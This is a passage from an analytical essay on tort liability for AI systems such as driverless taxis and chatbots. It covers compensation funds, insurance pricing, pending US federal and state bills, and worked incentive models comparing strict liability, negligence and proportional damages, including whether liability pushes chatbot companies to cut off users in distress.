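Even an imperfect fund can make the people who benefit from a system help compensate its victims, which Porat and Posner wanted and courts can't do. A levy on every ride or subscription collects from all users, so nobody has to identify the ones the system saved. It still wouldn't collect from pedestrians who are safer because of driverless cars.

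### Making the price follow the record

Under a flat levy, careful and careless developers pay the same amount. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that national compensation funds create the worst incentives of any form of insurance. His example is the US fund for oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The vaccine tax is also flat, because it depends on how many diseases a dose prevents, not on how many people were injured.

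Insurers usually handle this by combining a customer's own record with the average for its industry:

price = weight × own record + (1 − weight) × industry average

An insurer gives a customer's own record more weight when the customer has more data. Suppose the industry average is 60 paid injuries per million users and one developer has 20. If its record is long enough for a weight of 50%, its price is based on 40 injuries per million users, or $40 per user if each injury costs $1 million. A new company with the same injury rate but a weight of only 10% pays $56 per user. Waymo has enough crashes and miles for its record to count. A chatbot developer might go years without enough proven injuries to earn a meaningful discount, and a major new model could make its old record a poor guide to future injuries.

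In a December 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers reduce harm and when they only pay for it. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, making them bear part of each loss or refusing cover until they improve. Whether these measures outweigh the carelessness depends on the customers, the type of risk, the insurers and the level of competition among them.

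His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the US nuclear power industry. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums. Evidence from pollution insurance is more mixed. Insurance has sometimes made companies less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have made them more careful about disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks.

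Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement that many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Competing insurers would set prices with little investigation, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He prefers a requirement with these features:

- It covers only the few most advanced developers and a short list of catastrophic risks.
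- Each developer carries at least $2 billion of cover.
- The insurer has a strong financial rating and isn't a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of such cover could cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and that most would probably decline to provide more than about $500 million. Trout would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research.

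Trout's analysis is persuasive about disasters, but it offers little to most of the people injured by AI systems that help on average. A death after a chatbot conversation and a broken leg from a driverless taxi are the kind of routine injuries for which Trout expects insurance to improve safety least. Compulsory insurance would still ensure that a small developer could pay a judgment, but it wouldn't help claimants prove their cases unless the legislature also adopted something like Britain's rule.

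### Proposals in Congress

Some bills in Congress would expand AI liability, and others would limit it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse.

Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create federal claims for defective design and missing warnings. In October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed criminal and civil liability for developers and operators whose AI agents hack other systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls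 out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the bill as a draft, released on the same day as a Senate Democrat's plan for catastrophic AI risks.

The clearest proposal to limit liability is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors use them. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date documents explaining how its model works, how it performed in tests and what instructions shape its behavior. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in deliberate misconduct.

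The doctor in Selbst's example might have learned from those documents that her diagnostic tool barely helped women. If she still had no reason to doubt its output, the family might have no claim against her or the developer. Unlike the 1986 vaccine law, which took away claims but created a compensation fund, the RISE Act has no fund.

Other drafts would limit state AI laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

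A federal statute that overrides state laws doesn't always stop people from suing under state tort law. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a boating death even though Congress had barred states from setting their own safety standards by "law or regulation." In 2008 it blocked a claim over a heart catheter because the statute on medical devices used the broader word "requirement." A family's right to sue an AI developer could also depend on the wording of a federal statute, and on whether individuals can enforce a new federal duty of care.

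### Proposals in the states

State legislatures are divided too. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have, among other things, a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Since January 2026, people injured by a violation have been able to sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but they still have to link their injury to the violation.

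A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which didn't pass that year, would have made developers strictly liable to people other than the system's user. It would have applied when a model did something that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Unlike under ordinary negligence law, a developer would have been liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. But because the bill compared the model's conduct with a human's, it might not have covered a driverless taxi that reacted no worse than a careful driver but much more slowly than a computer could.

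A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most advanced AI systems from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The protection would apply only to developers that publish safety reports and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A family could still sue over a single suicide. The bill is almost the reverse of Trout's approach, which concentrates on catastrophes because ordinary incentives are weakest there.

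*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) opposes any special statutes for AI. It argues that general tort and contract rules have coped with earlier technologies, and that legislatures act before they understand a new one and tend to write rules that suit the largest companies. The vaccine crisis is the best counterexample, since ordinary lawsuits nearly ended the supply of a product that almost every child needed. But when Congress protected vaccine makers in 1986, two of three manufacturers had left the market. Waymo and OpenAI have kept expanding while people sue them, so AI developers who ask for similar protection have a much weaker case than the vaccine makers had.

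## What each rule leads developers to do

Liability rules also affect what developers do before anyone is hurt. A developer has to decide whether to release a system, how much to spend making it safer and whether to find out whom it injures. A rule that works well for one of these decisions can work badly for another.

Suppose the system in the running example causes 20 of the 60 serious injuries among its million users, and therefore saves 60 people. Each injury costs $1 million. The developer makes $12 million before paying damages, and for $5 million it could add a fix that prevents 10 of the 20 injuries. Assume the developer cares only about profit.

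Releasing the system with the fix would be best for everyone taken together, because there would be 50 injuries, compared with 60 without the fix and 100 without the system.

### One system under six rules

| Rule | Profit without the fix | Profit with the fix | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $12 million | $7 million | Releases it without the fix |
| Strict liability, perfect proof | −$8 million | −$3 million | Withdraws it |
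| Negligence, perfect proof | $2 million | $7 million | Releases it with the fix |
| All or nothing, proof from overall figures | $12 million | $7 million | Releases it without the fix |
| Proportional liability for every injury caused | −$8 million | −$3 million | Withdraws it |
| Proportional liability for negligence | $2 million | $7 million | Releases it with the fix |

Under immunity, the developer would spend $5 million on the fix and get nothing back. Under strict liability with perfect proof, the developer pays for all 20 injuries, or for 10 if it adds the fix. The fix saves the developer more than it costs, but the developer loses money either way. If it withdraws the system, injuries go back up to 100.

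Under negligence, a developer that leaves out the fix is careless, because the fix costs $5 million and prevents $10 million of harm, so it pays for the 10 injuries the fix would have prevented. If it adds the fix, it owes nothing, even to the 10 people the system still injures. The system stays available because those people bear their own losses.

Perfect proof of causation is a large assumption. If claimants have only the overall figures, the probability of causation is 33% without the fix and 20% with it. Both are below 50%, so claimants lose and the developer behaves as if it had immunity. Proportional liability avoids this problem, but it costs the developer as much as strict liability.

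The last row combines proportional damages with a negligence standard. Each of the 60 injured users had a one-in-six chance of being someone the fix would have protected, so the developer owes $10 million if it left the fix out and nothing otherwise. This gives the best outcome without identifying which 10 people the fix would have protected.

The strict liability in the table is stricter than American product liability law, which requires a defect. A design claim under the risk-utility test is more like the negligence rows. A case about a driverless car whose logs record what went wrong is therefore fairly close to the third row. A chatbot case with little evidence about what the user would otherwise have done may be closer to the fourth.

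### Charging for the benefit

A developer facing strict liability could raise its price instead of withdrawing. With the fix, it loses $3 million, or $3 per user. The system saves 60 people in a million from a $1 million injury, which is worth $60 to the average user, and anyone it injures receives damages. Users who understood this would be willing to pay a few dollars more.

Economists usually count this kind of price increase as an advantage of liability. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average. Without liability it sells for $10, and a buyer who thinks the harm is only 75 cents may buy one that isn't worth its full cost of $11. If the maker pays for the harm, the price rises to $11 and the buyer's mistake no longer affects the decision to buy.

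For a system with a net benefit, the more important mistake is underestimating its benefits. If Koopman is right that people give no credit for accidents that didn't happen, users may refuse to pay for added safety, or may switch to a competitor with lower liability costs. A human taxi driver generally pays only for careless accidents, so strict liability for driverless taxis alone would make human-driven taxis relatively cheaper, even though they are more dangerous.

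A developer can't recover any of the benefit through its prices when the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Suppose all 60 people saved are pedestrians. The passengers have no reason to pay more for the pedestrians' safety, and the developer can't charge the pedestrians. The developer withdraws the system because it would lose $3 million, although the system with its fix would have prevented a net $50 million of injuries. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls this "benefit externalization" and considers it one of the few distinct problems AI poses for tort law.

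Harm to bystanders creates the opposite problem. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish it by buying something else. The pedestrian whom Cruise's taxi dragged was such a stranger. A company that pays for every pedestrian it hits but earns nothing for those it spares will release too few systems. If it doesn't have to pay for the injuries either, it will spend too little on safety. Subtracting the benefits from damages would help the developer at the injured pedestrian's expense. A public subsidy of just over $3 million would keep the system on the road and still let the injured receive full compensation, but the government would need to know that the benefit was real.

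### How a 50% threshold changes behavior

In *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Shavell (1983) modeled what happens when courts can't always tell what caused an accident. In the simplest version, an accident costs $1,000. Natural causes create a 10% risk of an accident, and a company's activity adds 30 percentage points. The activity does $300 of harm on average, so it is worth doing only if the company gains more than that.

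Suppose the cause is unclear in two-thirds of the accidents the company causes and in half of the natural ones. The company then caused 80% of the unclear accidents, so a court using a 50% threshold makes it pay for all of them. Its expected bill is $350, and it may give up an activity worth $320 that should go ahead. If the cause is instead unclear in one-fifth of the company's accidents and three-quarters of the natural ones, the company caused only 44% of the unclear accidents and pays for none of them. Its expected bill falls to $240, and it may go ahead with an activity worth $270 that should not. Under proportional liability, the expected bill is $300 in both situations.

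The threshold also distorts spending on safety:

- A company that cuts its own risk from 30% to 6% prevents $240 of expected harm but saves $330 in damages, because its share of the unclear cases drops below 50%. It might therefore spend $300 on a precaution that isn't worth it.
- A company that is below the threshold anyway gets too little credit for being careful. In one of Shavell's examples, a precaution prevents $20 of harm but saves the company only $10.
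- Even a negligence rule can fail. In another example, a precaution costs $18 and prevents $20 of harm, but a careless company expects to pay only $15 because courts can trace just half of its accidents to it. With proportional damages it would expect to pay $30 and would take the precaution.

Shavell concludes that proportional liability leads to ideal behavior in the model, on the principle that a company should expect to pay for the increase in losses it creates. However, the model treats the natural risk as fixed, and a system with a net benefit lowers it. In the running example, injuries from other causes fall from 100 to 40 while the system causes 20 new ones. The system therefore reduces losses by $40 million, but the developer still owes $20 million under proportional liability. Shavell's result still holds for the fix, which saves the developer exactly the $10 million of harm it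 prevents, but not for the decision to release the system.

Shavell points out that negligence, by contrast, gives companies too much reason to engage in a dangerous activity, because a careful company pays nothing for the harm that remains. If the system in the example injured people without saving anyone, a developer that added the fix would still make $7 million while causing $10 million of harm. Negligence leads to the right decision in the original example only because the system has a large net benefit.

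Shavell did not recommend proportional damages for ordinary accidents, where the cause is usually clear. People would have a reason to sue even if there were only a 20% chance that the defendant caused their injury, and the two sides would have to argue about the exact probability instead of whether it is above 50%. The rule may be worth using despite these problems for environmental and health risks, where causation is often uncertain. Injuries involving chatbots seem similar.

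### Damages paid to the state

Shavell (2019) makes a more unusual proposal for driverless cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*. He imagines a future in which every car drives itself. In his example, two cars collide and the person in each loses $25,000, so the accident costs $50,000 in total.

If nobody is liable, each person bears a $25,000 loss. If each manufacturer is strictly liable for the harm its car does to the person in the other car, it pays $25,000 and recovers the money from its customers, for example through a charge per mile. The passengers receive compensation for their own injuries but pay for other people's through the charge, so an accident still costs each side $25,000. They have the same reasons to want a safer car or to travel less as they would without liability.

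Shavell would have manufacturers pay the damages to the state. Each passenger would then bear a $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000 through the mileage charge. Because each side would face the full $50,000, customers would demand the right amount of safety and travel the right distance. Under a fault rule, manufacturers would meet the required standard of safety to avoid liability, but passengers would still travel too much because they would ignore the other side's losses.

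One objection is that injured people would get nothing from the manufacturer and would have to rely on their own insurance. The model also covers only collisions between two driverless cars. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, ordinary strict liability already changes behavior, because without it neither the manufacturer nor the passenger would pay for the pedestrian's losses.

A practical advantage of paying the state is that, in the running example, the government could collect $20 million as soon as someone established that the system had caused 20 injuries, without knowing which 20. But the developer would still withdraw the system, because it would owe the same amount as under ordinary strict liability.

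### The incentive not to measure

A developer can learn a lot about who is injured by breaking its figures down by age or type of use. With the earlier breakdown, in which injuries among teenagers rise from 10 to 25, each of the 25 can show a probability of at least 60% that the system caused the injury. Together they can win $25 million, which is more than twice the developer's profit. Without the breakdown, none of them can win using the statistics.

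Suppose all 10 injuries that the fix prevents are among teenagers. Injuries among teenagers then fall to 15, and each claimant's minimum probability drops to 33%, which is too low to win.

| | Profit without the fix | Profit with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| No figures by age | $12 million | $7 million |
| Claimants have figures by age | −$13 million | $7 million |

If claimants have the figures, the developer adds the fix and makes $7 million. If nobody has them, it leaves out the fix and makes $12 million, and ten teenagers suffer serious injuries as a result. The developer therefore gains $5 million by not collecting the figures. Collecting them in private would put that gain at risk, because claimants in an American lawsuit can demand the developer's internal records.

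Under strict liability, if injured people can always prove their claims, the developer pays for injuries whether or not it has studied them. Studying them therefore doesn't add to its liability and may help it find cheap fixes. Immunity removes the legal risk of studying injuries, but also much of the reason to do so. Negligence encourages developers to study injuries if courts treat a failure to test as careless in itself. American courts have long expected manufacturers to know what reasonable testing would have shown, but claimants still have to prove what tests that were never done would have found.

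Proportional liability still discourages developers from collecting data if courts use the lowest probability that the evidence allows. The developer would owe $15 million with the figures by age and nothing without them. A court could instead treat a failure to collect cheap data like the deletion of records and assume the highest possible probability. The developer would then owe up to $60 million without the figures, so it would have a reason to collect them. This rule would be harsh on a small developer with too few users to measure a rare injury, so courts would need to limit it to data that the developer could realistically have obtained.

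Statistical proof can also make companies more careful, because it encourages injured people to sue. Daughety and Reinganum's *Population-Based Liability Determination, Mass Torts, and the Incentives for Suit, Settlement, and Trial* gives an example of a product with 1,000 buyers that harms either 10 or 50 of them, with equal probability. A buyer who is harmed should raise her estimate of the probability that the number is 50 from one in two to five in six, because she is five times as likely to be harmed in that case. If courts are more likely to find the company liable when the product harms more people, she has good reason to sue and to demand a larger settlement. The company then expects higher costs and has more reason to prevent injuries.

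In that model, the company already knows how many people its product harms, and a trial reveals the number. An AI developer may not know the number and may be able to avoid finding out. Plaintiffs would then bring the extra lawsuits without the evidence needed to win them, and the developer would no longer face much of the pressure to take care.

### Whether liability has made products safer

All of these models assume that companies respond to expected damages, but the evidence that they do is surprisingly thin. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of three products that faced many more lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s:

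- **Small aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years, and it then fell more slowly.
- **Cars.** John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five case studies of particular safety problems, he found that lawsuits were never necessary for an improvement but sometimes brought it about sooner.
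- **The whooping cough vaccine.** The surge in lawsuits that led Congress to step in left the vaccine itself essentially unchanged.

A later study of small aircraft found that strict liability had raised the accident rate, because it reduced sales of new planes and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Liability could likewise raise accident rates if it made driverless taxis so expensive that passengers went back to human drivers.

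Polinsky and Shavell argue that companies already have reasons to make widely sold products safe, since unsafe ones lose customers and attract regulators. Liability improves safety only where these pressures fall short, and it is expensive. For every dollar that injured people receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. In the running example, getting $10 million to injured users would require more than $10 million in legal costs, over twice the $5 million society gains from the fix.

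In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), Goldberg and Zipursky reply that a few inconclusive studies can't justify such doubts about a whole body of law. They consider aircraft and vaccines unusual products. A plane is useless if it can't stay in the air, so its maker would work hard to prevent crashes even without liability, and biology limits what a vaccine maker can change. They also cite a 1983 study in which executives of large companies said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

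Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that Polinsky and Shavell treat the market, regulators and courts as if they worked separately. A lawsuit may alert customers and regulators to a danger, and the market can take years to react without one. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people before a recall. Goldberg and Zipursky also believe that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its manufacturer to account, regardless of the accident statistics.

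In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and that their critics had cited no study showing that such liability reduced accidents. They also complained that the critics had ignored legal costs, which they compared to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

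Later research on medical malpractice is less favorable to the skeptics. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals generally became more common after several American states capped malpractice damages in the 2000s. Doctors and hospitals aren't manufacturers, but this is fairly direct evidence that weaker liability can lead to more injuries.

Research suggests that the amount of liability affects how much companies innovate. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation and very high costs with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that limits on malpractice liability reduced patenting of medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. But they also found that the number of new medical implants fell sharply after raw-material suppliers became afraid of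 lawsuits. An AI developer that sells its model to thousands of other businesses could be in a similar position to those suppliers.

The skeptics' argument is most persuasive for passengers in driverless taxis, who can read about crashes and choose another taxi. Regulators also watch these passengers' safety closely. The argument is weaker for chatbot users in distress, who can't easily compare chatbots' safety and have fewer regulators protecting them. It hardly applies to pedestrians. Software is also much easier to change than a vaccine, so a developer can do more in response to a lawsuit.

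### Whether liability makes chatbots cut people off

A developer can also respond to lawsuits by changing its product in ways that reduce its legal risk but make the product worse for users. Miers and Yeh predict that chatbot companies will do this if courts hold them responsible for suicides they can't always prevent. A company could give a crisis line's number at the first mention of distress or end the conversation. Some users would feel ashamed or rejected and stop talking about their problems. Miers and Yeh also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicidal users. They propose considering a liability shield similar to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post.

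The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer can make the system end every conversation about distress at no cost. Doing so prevents 10 of the 20 injuries the system causes, but 25 of the 60 people it would have saved are now injured, so total injuries rise from 60 to 75.

| Under strict liability | Injuries | Damages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System as sold | 60 | $20 million | −$8 million |
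| With the $5 million fix | 50 | $10 million | −$3 million |
| With conversations cut off | 75 | $10 million | $2 million |

The developer chooses to cut people off by ending their conversations. The 25 people it abandons will find it very hard to sue, because their chat logs show only a crisis line number. A negligence rule doesn't change this choice if courts accept the cut-off as a reasonable precaution, because the developer then makes $12 million with the cut-off and $7 million with the fix. It would prefer the fix only if losing customers over the cut-off cost it more than $5 million.

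Companies have acted in different ways since families began suing them. Character.AI's response is the closest to the prediction. In October 2025, about a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The ban applied to teenagers the app was helping as well as those it was harming. The company mentioned questions from regulators and recent news reports, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason.

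OpenAI mostly tried to improve the conversations instead. In the months after the Raines sued, it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and it released the GPT-5 update whose answers clinicians preferred. This suggests that liability can lead to more than blunt refusals. But OpenAI also faced regulators and bad publicity, and nobody has published data on whether users were better off after either company's changes.

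Miers and Yeh exaggerate the legal risk when they say that companies would be liable for any conversation later linked to harm. A family also has to prove causation and either a defect or carelessness. Companies may still be cautious, since being sued is expensive even for a company that wins.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* defends the proposed shield by citing the reason Congress passed Section 230. A court had exposed an online service called Prodigy to more liability because it moderated its forums, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. Liability for AI companies could similarly discourage monitoring. Adam Raine's parents are using flags from OpenAI's monitoring software as evidence against the company, and they would have less evidence if it had no such software.

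The comparison is also weak in another way, because Section 230 mainly protects websites from liability for other people's words, while a chatbot's replies are written by the company's own product. Techdirt also stresses that even specialists often can't predict suicide, and that about half of those who die by suicide deny suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks. That is a good reason not to blame a chatbot for missing subtle signs, but a poor defense when a user has plainly said that he is planning to kill himself.

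The opposing view is that lawsuits made companies act. The public learned what ChatGPT had written to Adam Raine because his parents sued, and Goldberg and Zipursky expect litigation to help regulators and customers by bringing such information to light. If the Raines are right about OpenAI's 2024 instruction not to end conversations about self-harm, a company with little fear of liability had weakened a safeguard on its own.

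A complete shield would put developers in the first row of the earlier table, where the fix always costs them more than it saves. A narrower shield could protect a company for using detection software but not for ignoring its warnings. For example, courts could refuse to treat flags alone as proof of carelessness if the company had tested its response to them and published what happened to the users. That would also give companies less reason to avoid measuring. Courts could discourage needless cut-offs by asking, under the ordinary risk-utility test, how a proposed safeguard would affect everyone who talks to the chatbot about distress.

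### When one company builds the model and another deploys it

The cases so far involve one company that builds the system, sells it and pays for the injuries. But many businesses buy access to a developer's model and build their own product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers.

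The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. It then negotiates a fee with each deployer, and each deployer decides whether to pay for further safety training before competing for customers. In the main version of the model, only the deployers bear the cost of accidents, through damaged reputations and penalties. The developer benefits from safety indirectly, because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model.

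Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so some of its gain is their loss. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work helps every deployer but it captures only part of that value when it negotiates fees. The deployers might collectively be willing to pay for a safer model, but they bargain separately.

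Deployers spend less on safety when the developer spends more, but overall safety does not fall. Larger fines raise safety but lower profits, which could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. A subsidy can raise both safety and profits at public expense.

This is a theoretical model of fairly minor errors, such as bad advice about canceling a booking, and it excludes catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Spending may therefore exceed what is best for the industry and still be too little for the people injured. The model also doesn't describe Waymo or ChatGPT well, since Waymo runs its own taxis and OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public.

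It fits a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool much better. The RISE Act would protect some developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems, leaving most of the liability with the hospital or doctor. Hospitals could demand a safer tool or a lower price, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model for all of them. If the tool barely helps women, as in Selbst's example, each hospital sees only a few of the missed diagnoses, and the developer has less reason to add them up.
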